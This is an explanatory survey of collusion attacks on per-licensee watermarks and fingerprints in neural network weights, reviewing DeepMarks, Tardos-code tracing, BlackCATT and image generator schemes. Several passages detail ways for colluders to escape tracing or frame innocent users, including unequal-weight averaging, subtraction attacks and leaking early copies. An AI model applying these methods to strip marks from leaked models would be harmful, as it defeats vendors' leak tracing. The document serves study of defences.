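# Collusion attacks on model watermarks and fingerprints

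## What colluding holders of marked copies do

A trained neural network is stored as a long list of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, alter it or pass it on. A company that licenses its model can hide a different mark in each customer's copy, so that it can trace a leaked copy to the customer who released it. In a collusion attack, several customers combine their differently marked copies into one model. They aim to make a model that works about as well as any single copy but can't be traced to any of them.

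Suppose a vendor has five licensees, A to E. If the vendor embeds the same mark in all five copies, the mark is a watermark, and it identifies only the model's owner. If each copy carries its own mark, the marks are fingerprints, and a leaked copy can be traced to the licensee who received it. In *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) explain that a vendor needs fingerprints because proof of ownership establishes that someone infringed the licence, but not who. They note that Meta released its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers, yet it appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent within days.

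The literature uses "watermark" and "fingerprint" inconsistently. Liu and colleagues call their licensee-specific marks watermarks. Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026) note in *BlackCATT* that work on model ownership often reserves "fingerprint" for a trait that a model has without anyone embedding it. The traditional sense of "fingerprint", a deliberate mark unique to each user, is the relevant one for collusion.

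In white-box checking, the vendor looks for a mark in the model's weights. In *DeepMarks*, Chen, Rohani and Koushanfar (2018) multiply the averaged weights of a marked layer by a secret matrix and compare the result with the users' codes. Black-box checking needs only the model's outputs. The vendor sends a trigger, an input that it trained the marked copy to answer in a chosen way, and checks whether the model gives that answer. Some image generators mark every picture they produce, so the vendor can check any output.

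Researchers disagree about which kind of access a vendor can count on. Liu and colleagues expect owners to get hold of suspect weights through court-ordered disclosure or grey-market purchases, and treat black-box reading as supporting evidence. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues think a suspect is unlikely to open its weights to scrutiny. The kind of access matters here because averaging has a simple effect on a mark in the weights, but its effect on an answer the model was trained to give is much less predictable.

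### Averaging the weights

Users who pool their marked copies form a coalition of size K. Their simplest attack is weight averaging, which sets each parameter of a new model to its mean across the K copies. This takes no training data and very little computing power. They could instead take each parameter from a randomly chosen member's copy. *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (2023) reports that this behaved similarly to averaging in preliminary experiments. They could also keep the copies separate and combine their answers by vote.

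Write w0 for the model before marking and d_j for the change that the vendor makes for licensee j, who then holds w0 + d_j. The mean of K copies is

(1/K) × [(w0 + d_1) + … + (w0 + d_K)] = w0 + (1/K) × (d_1 + … + d_K)

All K copies contain w0, so their mean contains it in full. Each fingerprint appears in only one copy, so averaging reduces it to 1/K of its strength.

Suppose that A, B, C and D collude (K = 4), that the five fingerprints point in mutually perpendicular directions, and that the vendor's detector gives 1 for a licensee's mark in that licensee's own copy and 0 for everyone else's. On the averaged model, it gives 0.25 for A, B, C and D, and 0 for E. A vendor who accuses anyone scoring above 0.5 would accuse nobody. Without noise, the detector could still separate the four colluders from E, but each colluder's signal is now a quarter as large, so noise from later fine-tuning or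 from rounding the weights can more easily hide it. The four weakened marks combined are half as long as one original mark (the square root of 4 × 1/16), so the averaged model is closer to the unmarked model than any colluder's copy was.

Colluders can contribute unequally. A weighted mean scales each fingerprint by its owner's weight, so a member who contributes a tenth of the mixture leaves a fingerprint at a tenth of its original strength, and the other members are more exposed.

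Averaging does not weaken a watermark common to all copies. If each copy's change is the sum of a shared part c and a personal part e_j, the mean is w0 + c + (1/K) × (e_1 + … + e_K), which keeps c at full strength. A vendor who embeds both kinds of mark in the weights can therefore still prove ownership of the averaged model, even if the vendor can no longer identify the leakers.

A coalition can also compare its copies, which a lone user cannot do. Boneh and Shaw described this attack for software, documents, music and video in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*. Users can locate the fingerprint by finding where their copies differ, and then alter it. With models, subtracting B's weights from A's cancels w0 and c and leaves the difference between the two fingerprints, but it does not reveal w0.

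### Why the combined copy works, and why its trigger answers may not

Averaging the copies' weights is not guaranteed to produce a usable model, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. The mean of two good networks that started from different random weights can be worthless. Averaging is more likely to work on copies of one vendor's model because they all start at w0 and move only a little. The usual explanation is that they lie in one connected region of low loss (loss is the error that training tries to reduce). If the loss is bowl-shaped between the copies, the averaged model's loss is no higher than the average loss of the copies. *The Stable Signature* (2023), a paper on watermarking image generators, compares the attack to "model soups", an established practice of averaging fine-tuned models.

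The experiments mostly support this account. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues simulated 20 data owners who jointly trained VGG16, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 picture set, and gave each owner's copy its own triggers. Averaging two copies kept accuracy high on the ordinary task but drastically reduced it on the triggers. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (Fei, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that averaged image generators still made high-quality pictures, although the extracted mark matched no colluder well. But copies can also become too different to combine well. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues report that copies which learn different marks may drift apart until sharing updates harms the main task, for example in networks with batch normalization, a layer type that rescales signals by their statistics. Fei and colleagues deliberately make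 copies incompatible as a defence.

Combining copies harms the trigger answers but not the ordinary task, because all the copies learned the ordinary task but each learned its own trigger answers. Suppose the unmarked model gives a trigger picture a score of 3 for "frog" and 0 for "cat" and "dog". The vendor trains A's copy until "cat" scores 5 and B's copy until "dog" scores 5. If scores simply averaged, the combined copy would have "frog" at 3 and the other two at 2.5, and would answer "frog", which is neither member's answer. Halving a trained preference can therefore remove all sign of it from the final answer, whereas a mark in the weights can still be measured at half strength.

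Real networks are less predictable than that, because averaging the weights does not average the scores. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues write that in deeper networks with harder tasks, the combined model's trigger answers often become largely uncorrelated with those of the original copies. *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* reports that black-box tracing failed when the copies began from different initial weights, probably because they had learned the same trigger labels through features too different to combine.

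### Related attacks, and whether anyone has done this

Fine-tuning and pruning (setting some weights to zero) can also damage marks, but one user can do either alone. That user has no second copy to compare, so they must disturb the mark without knowing where it is. *The Stable Signature* tested such an attack by fine-tuning a marked image generator to remove its mark, and artifacts appeared in the images before the mark had weakened much. A coalition can average its copies first, then fine-tune or prune the result.

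Model merging uses the same arithmetic for another purpose. A developer combines a marked model with other expert models to gain their skills, and the marked model's owner wants to show that it was part of the merge. *MergePrint* (Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues, 2025) trains ownership marks to survive merging by optimising them against a simulated merged model. These marks do not have to distinguish one licensee from another.

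Non-exhaustive searches of news reports and research papers found no documented case of users pooling marked copies of a model to hide a leak. However, a successful attack would look to outsiders like an unsolved leak. The closest known event involved a single copy. Dataconomy (2024) and VentureBeat reported that Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, had confirmed the leak of an older Mistral model and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer. Mensch described the leaked copy as watermarked but did not say whether the company had used the mark to identify the customer.

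The incident does show that vendors give marked weights to selected customers and that those weights leak. Collusion takes little further effort and may not even require a second person. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues point out that one participant could pose as two and collect two copies.

### What the coalition wants the vendor to find

A coalition may try to erase every mark so that the vendor cannot recognize the model as its own. Averaging alone is poorly suited to this when the weights also hold a shared watermark. A more modest aim is to garble the fingerprint so that it matches nobody on the vendor's register. The vendor then knows that the model is its own and that someone leaked it, but cannot tell who. The third aim is to frame an outsider, by combining the copies of A and B into one whose mark the vendor reads as E's. Fei and colleagues warn that averaging can produce either of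 the last two outcomes.

Framing a chosen victim takes more knowledge than escaping detection. *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (2026) describes both attacks on sound recordings. To escape detection, colluders need only their recordings, which they average equally, and they succeed if the decoded code belongs to none of them. To frame someone, they must also know their own codes and those of possible victims, which they use to choose unequal mixing shares. A vendor can withhold that knowledge by keeping the codes secret, but a garbled code could still resemble an innocent user's by accident.

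Under the marking assumption, which Boneh and Shaw introduced, a coalition's combined copy can carry only a symbol that at least one member holds at the same position of the code. If every member has a 0 at a position, the combined copy must also have a 0 there, but if some have a 0 and others a 1, it can have either. *Worst case attacks against binary probabilistic traitor tracing codes* (2009) gives two reasons for this assumption. Members who compare copies cannot detect a symbol that is identical in all of them, and they cannot create a symbol that none of them has without the owner's secret key.

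*AquaLoRA* (2024) tested collusion directly on image generators. It merged two marked models in equal parts, extracted the bits from the merged model, and averaged them separately for each combination of the two models' original bits.

| Bit in model 1 | Bit in model 2 | What the assumption permits | Mean extracted bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | only 0 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.47 |
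| 1 | 1 | only 1 | 0.97 |

Where the models agreed on a bit, it was recovered with an error of 3 or 4 percent, and where they differed, the result was close to random. *The Stable Signature* had reported the same pattern a year earlier and described it as surprising, since the marks had not been designed for it. The assumption holds less well for trained trigger answers. A classifier with ten possible labels can answer with one that no member's copy learned, as in the "frog" example, and every such answer violates the assumption.

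A four-bit example shows how the assumption helps the vendor. Suppose A holds 0011 and B holds 0101. They agree on the first and last bits, so those stay fixed, and averaging their copies can yield only 0001, 0011, 0101 or 0111. If the middle two bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, each result has a one in four chance. Two of the results match a colluder's code. An innocent holder E could be framed if E's code were 0111, but not if it were 1000, since none of the four results matches that code.

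Longer codes make such exact hits rare, but the vendor still struggles to catch colluders without accusing innocent users. *The Stable Signature* uses 48-bit marks. Two random 48-bit codes agree on about 24 positions, and on the rest the averaged copy matches a given colluder half the time, so each colluder can expect about 36 matching bits, compared with 24 for an innocent licensee. A vendor who wants at most a one-in-a-million chance of matching an unmarked picture to a given user must require at least 41 matches, and both colluders will usually fall short. Lowering the threshold to 36 catches each of them somewhat more than half the time. But an innocent user then reaches it by chance about once in 2,800 cases, so a vendor with 10,000 licensees should expect three or four false accusations.

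White-box access lets the vendor recover more than decoded bits. From averaged weights, Liu and colleagues recover the share of the coalition that holds each symbol at each position, so they can tell a three-to-one split among four members from a two-to-two split. Even this evidence becomes weaker as the vendor signs up more licensees, because different coalitions become more likely to produce the same shares.

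## Anti-collusion codes in a model's weights and the DeepMarks tests

Collusion-resistant codes predate the marking of neural networks. In 1998, Boneh and Shaw, whose marking assumption limits what a coalition can do at each position, published codes for any kind of digital data. Their codes tolerate a small probability ε that the tracing goes wrong, and some chance of error is unavoidable. Suppose a vendor finds a word made of the majority bit at each position among the codewords of three users, A, B and C. At each position, any two of the users include at least one who holds the majority bit, so any pair could have made this word. No user belongs to all three pairs, so whomever the vendor accuses might be innocent.

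A code must be long to resist every permitted mixture. According to Peikert, Shelat and Smith, in *Lower bounds for collusion-secure fingerprinting*, Boneh and Shaw's construction needs on the order of c³ log(1/(cε)) bits to resist a coalition of size c. Liu, Trappe and colleagues (2005), in *Multimedia Fingerprinting Forensics for Traitor Tracing*, estimated that a version of that construction for 1,024 users would need around a million bits, compared with around a hundred for their own codes. The two lengths are not directly comparable, because Liu, Trappe and colleagues assume that colluders average their copies, whereas Boneh and Shaw let them choose any available symbol at every position.

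### Perpendicular marks and overlapping marks

A vendor can mark a picture or recording by adding a faint noise-like signal to it. In orthogonal fingerprinting, each user's signal is perpendicular to every other user's. A space of v dimensions has only v mutually perpendicular directions, so the scheme can serve at most v users.

Averaging also makes colluders harder to distinguish from innocent users. *Joint Coding and Embedding for Collusion-Resistant Fingerprinting*, by Trappe, Wu and Liu, shows that if every mark has length 1, the average of K marks lies √((K−1)/K) from each colluder's mark and √((K+1)/K) from an innocent user's. These distances are 0.71 and 1.22 for two colluders, and 0.95 and 1.05 for ten. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier result that on the order of √(v/log v) colluders are enough to defeat the scheme, where v is the number of dimensions. Quadrupling v therefore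 less than doubles the number of colluders an attacker needs.

The effect appeared in a small test with 30 users of a network that reads handwritten digits. When three users averaged their copies, a threshold of 0.3 identified exactly those three. With seven colluders, any threshold low enough to catch all seven also flagged an innocent user.

Trappe, Wu and colleagues (2003), in *Anti-collusion fingerprinting for multimedia*, deliberately let users' marks overlap. All users share the same v perpendicular signals, and each user's codeword determines whether each signal is added (1) or subtracted (0). The vendor reads a 1 only where the averaged copy has the signal at full positive strength, which happens only if every colluder has a 1 there. The combined word is the logical AND of the colluders' codewords. For instance, 1110 and 1101 give 1100. An AND code with resilience K is a set of codewords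 in which every group of K or fewer users has a different AND. The majority-bit problem disappears because a given coalition can produce only one word, but this depends on the designers' assumption that the coalition will average its copies.

The simplest such code gives each user a single 0, in a different position for each user, and 1s everywhere else. The positions of the zeros in the combined word then show who colluded. This code needs as many positions as there are users, so it saves nothing over orthogonal marks.

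### Codes from block designs

Trappe and his co-authors built shorter codes from balanced incomplete block designs. A (v,k,1) design arranges v points into blocks of k points each, so that every pair of points appears in exactly one block. There are v(v−1)/2 pairs and each block contains k(k−1)/2 of them, so the design has v(v−1)/(k(k−1)) blocks. The vendor assigns one block to each user, whose codeword has 0s at the block's points and 1s elsewhere.

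The combined word of a coalition has a 0 wherever any member's block has a point. Two blocks share at most one point, because otherwise some pair of points would appear in two blocks. Each colluder's block can therefore cover at most one of the k points in an innocent user's block, so covering all of them takes at least k colluders. If a coalition has at most k−1 members, accusing everyone whose 0s all appear in the combined word identifies exactly the coalition's members.

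For a fixed k, the number of users a code can support grows roughly with the square of its length. With k = 3, a code of 79 positions supports 1,027 users but resists at most two colluders. To support 1,000 users and resist five colluders (k = 6), the formula requires at least 174 positions.

### How DeepMarks writes and reads the code

DeepMarks embeds anti-collusion codes, which were earlier used in images, in a neural network's weights. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) describes it as a combination of Uchida and colleagues' existing method for watermarking weights with an anti-collusion code.

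The vendor first turns user j's codeword into coefficients b_ij, writing +1 for each 1 and −1 for each 0. It then combines v secret perpendicular unit vectors, u_1 to u_v, into a fingerprint:

f_j = b_1j u_1 + b_2j u_2 + … + b_vj u_v

(The 2018 preprint misprints the index on u; the 2019 publication corrects it.) To put f_j into the model, the vendor picks a convolutional layer, averages its weights over the output channels and strings the result into a vector w. A secret random matrix X projects w down to v numbers. The vendor then fine-tunes the trained model to minimise

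L = L0 + γ MSE(f_j − Xw)

where L0 is the loss for the ordinary task, MSE is the mean squared error and γ, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how hard the training pushes Xw towards the fingerprint. The network has far more weights than its task needs, so it can usually satisfy both terms.

To read the fingerprint in a suspect model, the vendor computes Xw from the model's weights and takes its inner product with each u_i. This gives v scores, which are close to +1 or −1 in a copy that hasn't been combined with others. The vendor converts each score above 0.85 to a 1 and every other score to a 0, then looks for a group of users whose codewords give the same bits when ANDed together. Every step before the threshold is linear, so averaging the weights of the marked layer across copies averages their scores exactly.

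The (7,3,1) design gives a code for seven users:

| User | Codeword | Positions of the 0s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0010111 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 2 | 0101101 | 1, 3, 6 |
| 3 | 0111010 | 1, 5, 7 |
| 4 | 1001011 | 2, 3, 5 |
| 5 | 1011100 | 2, 6, 7 |
| 6 | 1100110 | 3, 4, 7 |
| 7 | 1110001 | 4, 5, 6 |

Suppose users 6 and 7 average their copies. Their coefficients are [1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1] and [1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, 1], and the mean is [1, 1, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0]. Only the first two scores pass the threshold, so the vendor reads 1100000. Only users 6 and 7 have a 1 in both of those positions, so the vendor can identify them as the colluders.

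Both versions of the DeepMarks paper misprint user 4's codeword as 1101011. The second digit should be 0, as in the table above, which follows Liu, Trappe and colleagues. With the misprinted codeword, users 4, 6 and 7 together would also produce 1100000, and the vendor could not tell whether user 4 had taken part.

This code resists two colluders but fails with three. Any three of users 4 to 7 produce 1000000, as do all four together, so if three of them collude, the fourth is equally suspect.

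The threshold is part of the reason that different coalitions can produce the same result. Before thresholding, users 4, 5 and 6 give the scores [1, −1/3, −1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, −1/3], and users 5, 6 and 7 give [1, 1/3, 1/3, −1/3, 1/3, −1/3, −1/3]. A vendor with clean scores could tell the two coalitions apart, but rounding every score below 0.85 to 0 removes the difference. Chen and colleagues mention detectors from multimedia work that use the unrounded scores, but they chose the simple threshold.

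### The 2018 tests and the 2019 changes

The main experiments used two image classifiers, a small convolutional network for MNIST's handwritten digits and a wide residual network for CIFAR-10 images. A (31,6,1) code gave 31 users 31-bit codewords, with a theoretical limit of five colluders. Marking did not reduce accuracy, which went from 99.52 to 99.72 percent on MNIST and from 91.85 to 92.03 percent on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning without a fingerprint achieved about the same accuracy.

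For each coalition size, Chen and colleagues drew 10,000 random coalitions and averaged their members' copies of the model. With up to five colluders, DeepMarks identified every colluder and flagged no innocent user, on both networks. With more than five, the detection rate fell and eventually settled at 19.35 percent. A smaller (13,4,1) code worked for up to three colluders, which was its limit.

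The figure of 19.35 percent is 6/31, the rate a vendor would achieve by accusing six of the 31 users at random. The two probably match because, when several groups of users fitted a word, Chen and colleagues averaged the detection rate over them. A large coalition's blocks cover every position, so the combined word is all 0s and carries no information about who took part. In this code, producing that word takes at least six users, and exactly 31 groups of six can do it, with each user in six of them. Averaging over those 31 smallest groups gives 6/31 whoever the colluders were.

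The vendor could still decode single users' codewords without error when pruning had removed enough weights to start harming the ordinary task, which was over 95 percent on MNIST and over 90 percent on CIFAR-10. Coalitions of up to five users remained traceable at pruning rates of 10, 50 and 99 percent, and also after the researchers retrained the marked models on the ordinary task alone.

In the version published in 2019, Chen and colleagues tested 1,000 coalitions of each size and embedded the marks in five passes over the training data. The preprint had tested 10,000 coalitions of each size and mostly used 20 passes. Embedding took 5.2 percent of the original training time on MNIST and 2.6 percent on CIFAR-10, and the vendor has to repeat it for every customer. They also replaced the retraining test with one that added random noise to the weights, and the noise harmed the classifier before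 it harmed the codeword. This is weaker evidence than the preprint's about whether the codeword survives fine-tuning, because training moves weights in particular directions, not at random.

DeepMarks also added a larger code, listed as (133,11,1). No such design exists, since the formula would give it 159.6 users. The intended code was probably (133,12,1), which serves 133 users and resists 11 colluders.

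A new comparison tested DeepMarks against Uchida and colleagues' watermarks, with a different watermark for each user. Three users averaged the marked layer of their CIFAR-10 models. DeepMarks identified all three, while the detection rate for the Uchida watermarks was 3.84 percent. But the Uchida method had no procedure for tracing colluders, so the researchers supplied one that chose at random among all the groups of users that fitted. The combined DeepMarks model's accuracy of 92.14 percent is a more useful result, because it shows that averaging the layer did not reduce accuracy.

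The most damaging new result came from overwriting, in which an attacker uses the same method to embed their own fingerprint. Overwriting a different layer did not harm the original mark. Overwriting the same layer left 6 percent of the bits wrong on MNIST, about two in each codeword, and 1 percent on CIFAR-10, while task accuracy stayed high. Detection dropped sharply when small coalitions overwrote the marked layer before averaging it. Chen and colleagues reply that the layer's position is secret, but their averaging tests assume that the colluders know it, and such colluders could also overwrite the layer.

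### What the perfect scores depend on

The block design guarantees perfect tracing of up to five colluders once every bit is read correctly. Testing ten thousand coalitions of each size adds nothing to a proof that covers them all. Chen and colleagues come close to saying this when they call their detection scheme "completely independent of the underlying network architecture and the dataset". The tests could instead establish that fine-tuning writes the codeword cleanly into the weights and that the codeword stays readable after later changes. The training procedure partly ensures the clean writing, since in the 2019 version training stops when the codeword decodes without error.

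The preprint places the marks in the first convolutional layer. On the MNIST network, that layer applies 3×3 filters to a single-channel image, so averaging over its output channels leaves only nine numbers, too few to set 31 scores independently. Either the marks went into another layer or the method differed from the one described.

The tests did not show the saving in code length that motivated block designs either. The 7-, 13- and 31-user codes all have as many positions as users, like orthogonal marks. For 31 users and 31 positions, the simple code with one 0 per user would do better than the block design if the scores were free of noise. A lone 0 among K colluders gives a score of 1 − 2/K, which stays below 0.85 for up to 13 colluders. But the block design tolerates errors, while in the simple code one misread bit is enough to get an innocent user accused or a colluder cleared.

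Noise was the main concern in the earlier multimedia work. Trappe, Wu and Liu simulated three colluders against a 20-user code with 16 positions, adding the marks to random signals at least as strong as the marks. When the marks were weak, the detector missed colluders and implicated innocent users. Raising the threshold caught more colluders but also implicated more innocent users, because every user starts as a suspect and each 1 the detector reads clears some of them. A vendor could face the same trade-off with a model whose weights have changed a great deal since it was marked.

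Chen and colleagues also tested only averages in which every member contributes equally. Suppose a member contributes a share w of the mixture and is the only one with a 0 at some position. The score there is (1 − w) − w = 1 − 2w, which exceeds 0.85 when w is below 7.5 percent, and the vendor reads a 1. If user 6 contributes 95 percent and user 7 contributes 5 percent, the scores are [1, 1, −0.9, −1, 0.9, 0.9, −0.9]. These decode to 1100110, which is user 6's codeword, so user 7 escapes detection. In a coalition of five, at least one member must contribute a fifth or more and cannot escape this way.

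Colluders can do better by subtracting. *Statistically secure anti-collusion code design for median attack robustness for practical fingerprinting* reports that anti-collusion codes are vulnerable to linear-combination attacks. For example, three users of the 31-user code could add the weights of A and B and subtract those of C. This keeps the original model at full strength, since 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Where A and C have a 0 and B has a 1, the score is −1 + 1 + 1 = 1. The vendor reads a 1, which clears A. The position where B and C both have a 0 clears B in the same way. Where only C has a 0, the score is 3, which also reads as a 1 and clears C. Unless all three blocks meet at a single point, the three colluders escape a code that should catch five. An attentive vendor would see from the scores of 3 that someone had done more than average the weights, but the DeepMarks threshold treats them as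 1s. The DeepMarks tests did not address whether a network combined in this way still works well.

Computing the scores requires white-box access. In the DeepMarks procedure, the suspect provides this access by sending the owner the averaged weights of the marked layer. A thief could send weights from another model instead.

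## Marks read from behaviour: tracing colluders or disabling the combined copy

A vendor who can't inspect a suspect model's weights must rely on its answers. A classifier answers each trigger with one label, so the vendor can't measure a mark at half strength as DeepMarks does. No simple rule, such as the logical AND, predicts which label a combined copy will give. Researchers have therefore used Tardos codes, which work however the colluders combine their copies, provided that the marking assumption holds and the combined copy answers each trigger with a label that some member's copy learned.

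### How Tardos codes score users

All users' copies learn the same triggers, but each copy learns its own user's labels for them. For each trigger, the vendor draws a secret set of probabilities, one per label, and then picks every user's label at random according to those probabilities. Some labels are therefore common among users and others rare.

The vendor shows the triggers to the suspect model one at a time and keeps a running score for every user. Suppose the model answers with a label that had probability p. In the version that Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues use, the scores change as follows:

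- a user whose assigned label matches the answer gains √((1−p)/p)
- a user whose assigned label differs loses √(p/(1−p))

A match adds 3 if p = 0.1 but only 1 if p = 0.5, because sharing a common label is weaker evidence. A mismatch subtracts 1/3 if p = 0.1 and 1 if p = 0.5.

An innocent user's labels are independent of the suspect model, so at p = 0.1 they match one time in ten. The expected change in that user's score per trigger is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1/3 = 0. It is also zero for every other p, because the expected gain and the expected loss both equal √(p(1−p)). The variance per trigger is always 1, so after 250 triggers an innocent user's score will typically be within about 16 points of zero (the square root of 250). Colluders can't change this by combining their copies differently, because they don't know the innocent user's labels.

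The colluders' scores rise because the combined copy keeps answering with their labels. Suppose, for simplicity, that all ten labels are equally likely and that a combined copy of K users answers each trigger with the label of a randomly chosen colluder. Each colluder then gains 3/K points per trigger on average. After 250 triggers, the average total is 375 points each for two colluders and 150 each for five.

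The vendor accuses anyone whose score passes a threshold, which depends on the number of triggers and the risk of false accusation the vendor accepts. For ten labels, 250 triggers and a risk of at most one in a million, the formula that Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues use gives a threshold of about 141. Two colluders would score well above it, and five would score only slightly above it. The vendor wants to catch at least one colluder, whereas the goal in DeepMarks is to catch all of them.

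### When the combined copy gives an answer that no member's copy learned

Averaged classifiers often break the marking assumption, as in the earlier example where a "cat" copy and a "dog" copy combined to answer "frog". Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues measure this with the marking assumption violation rate, the share of triggers on which the combined copy's label matches none of the colluders' labels. If two colluders' copies give different labels for a trigger and the combined copy picks a label at random, it violates the assumption 80 percent of the time with ten possible labels and 98 percent with a hundred.

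Every violation lowers all the colluders' scores. In the simplified case above, two colluders' scores stay above the threshold on average until about half of the answers are violations. Five colluders' scores fall below it once violations reach about 4 percent, although the vendor can tolerate slightly more because it needs only the highest of the five to exceed the threshold. Violations mainly let colluders escape, and they don't make innocent users look guilty as long as the wrong answers are unrelated to those users' labels.

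Earlier work avoided the problem by using only easy tasks. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González introduced Tardos codes for classifiers in 2023 and extended them the next year to federated learning, in which many data owners train a model together without sharing their data. Using a small network that read handwritten digits, they could reliably accuse at least one member of a coalition of up to six. In their 2025 paper *Collusion-resistant Black-box Watermarking in Federated Learning through Weight Relevance Analysis*, they examined why this sometimes failed. Copies they trained normally on the triggers soon answered every trigger correctly but still lost their ability to expose colluders, because the training had confined the marks to a small, weak group of neurons. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, largely fixed this in the small network. Scaling down the less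 important weights before embedding the marks helped further, though less so after the colluders fine-tuned their combined copy.

When Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues tried dropout on larger networks, it didn't make the marks resistant to collusion.

### BlackCATT: training the marks to survive an average

BlackCATT, the 2026 scheme of Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues, tackles the violations directly. Its setting is federated learning with 20 data-owners. In each round, ten of them train their copies on their own data and send the results to a central aggregator, which acts as the vendor. The aggregator averages their changes, applies the average to all 20 copies, renews each copy's mark and sends the copies back. The scheme keeps the copies separate because marking a single merged model afresh each round would mean teaching it a whole set of trigger answers from scratch, which either disrupts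 the model's main task or leaves the answers poorly learned.

The scheme uses 250 triggers, which start as images of random noise. For each owner's copy, the aggregator picks five other owners, simulates collusion by averaging the copy with each of theirs in turn, and checks how the five averaged models label the triggers. Training compares each average's output with both owners' full sets of labels and penalises only the smaller of the two errors, so the average can be closer to either owner's labels. The aggregator also changes the triggers' pixels slightly so that small differences between copies are enough to produce the right labels. Without this adjustment, the marks took much longer to learn.

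A variant of BlackCATT for networks with batch normalization, such as ResNet18, stops the copies from drifting apart by keeping their outputs similar on a separate set of ordinary images. In the experiments, this set was 500 unlabelled pictures of paintings, unrelated to the main task.

Ordinary trigger training could identify a single leaker about as well as BlackCATT but failed against coalitions. The results for BlackCATT at the final training round, over 100 random coalitions of each size, were:

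| Network and task | Missed, two colluders | Missed, five colluders |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The number of labels probably accounts for part of the difference between the two rows. With 100 equally likely labels, a match adds almost 10 points, and each of five colluders would score about 497 points on average, against a threshold of about 313. The average colluder would fall below the threshold only if more than about a third of the answers were violations, compared with 4 percent for ten labels. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues note that work on traitor tracing often treats tracing as a sufficient deterrent even with a miss rate of about one half, since colluders cannot tell whether they will be caught.

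The scheme was also fairly robust when colluders took whole layers from randomly chosen members instead of averaging, although training had simulated only averaging. After colluders pruned the combined copy and fine-tuned it with all their data, detection remained likely with up to three colluders on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100.

Leaking an early copy was much more effective. Owners receive a new copy in every round and can keep an old one. VGG16 was nearly as accurate at round 250 (86.5 percent) as at the end (87.6 percent). When pairs of owners combined their round-250 copies, the final triggers missed all of them, and even the triggers from round 250 missed 63 percent. For ResNet18, the final triggers missed 72 percent of pairs who leaked their round-250 copies, and the colluders lost 1.3 percentage points of accuracy. Adjusting the triggers five times per round instead of once cut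 the miss rate to 43 percent, but it required more computing and slightly lowered the model's best accuracy.

### Testing for false accusations

The guarantee against false accusations assumes that the triggers are independent of the labels assigned to users. BlackCATT weakens this assumption by adjusting the triggers to fit those labels. If an adjusted trigger leads networks in general to predict a particular label, users assigned that label may gain points toward an accusation whenever someone tests an unrelated model.

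The experiments produced no false accusations at the intended risk of one in a million, but they were too small to measure such a low rate. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues therefore raised the permitted risk to 10 percent. At that setting, the scheme never accused the wrong owner when there were one or two colluders. With five colluders, it accused the wrong owner in 1.0 percent of cases with 20 owners, 4.2 percent with 40 and 1.0 percent with 60. When tested on 250 independently trained models that carried no marks, it accused someone in 8.4 percent of cases.

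These rates are all below 10 percent, but they are little evidence of whether the one-in-a-million limit holds, because a small dependence between triggers and labels could matter much more in the extreme tail. A different setting of the code, which made the label probabilities more equal, sometimes led to false accusations against specific users, particularly after colluders had heavily pruned and retrained a VGG16 model. The retrained model reverted to the biases of its ordinary task, which could match an innocent owner's labels.

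BlackCATT also depends on an honest aggregator, which sees every copy and could join a coalition. All the owners in the experiments had similar data, whereas owners such as hospitals or banks might hold quite different records. Someone who runs a stolen model could filter out triggers made of noise, and triggers that look like natural pictures worked less well. The tests covered only classifiers, whose answers come from a fixed list of labels.

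### Image generators: a mark in every picture

When an image generator marks every picture, the vendor needs no triggers because a separate network can read the user's mark as a string of bits. Fei and colleagues extended the merging test from *The Stable Signature* to several methods, all with Stable Diffusion 2. These included *AquaLoRA*, personalised normalisation (their own earlier method), and WOUAF, which adjusts a generator's weights according to the user's code. For each method, they took 20 random pairs of copies and averaged the two copies in each pair.

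| Method | FID of combined copy | Bits matching user A | Bits matching user B | Colluder detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised normalisation | 24.19 | 76.4% | 76.3% | 53% |
| *The Stable Signature* | 23.82 | 75.4% | 75.0% | 41% |
| WOUAF | 23.65 | 76.8% | 75.2% | 47% |
| *AquaLoRA* | 27.79 | 70.6% | 71.4% | 45% |
| New method, no defence | 23.55 | 74.6% | 74.7% | 47% |

FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better. Single copies scored between about 24 and 25, so averaging did little or no harm to image quality except with *AquaLoRA*, where FID rose by about 3. The detection column uses a threshold that allows one false match in 10,000 comparisons. On single copies, the readers recovered between 95 and 99.6 percent of the bits.

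The 75 percent matches the 36 out of 48 bits calculated earlier for two random codes, which is the half they share plus about half of the rest.

Larger coalitions fit a similar pattern. If the combined copy took the majority bit at each position, each colluder would match 75 percent of the bits in a coalition of three, 69 percent in one of five, 62 percent in one of ten and 59 percent in one of twenty. Fei and colleagues report results for these larger coalitions for four methods, with measured averages of 72–77, 67–71, 61–64 and 56–59 percent, respectively.

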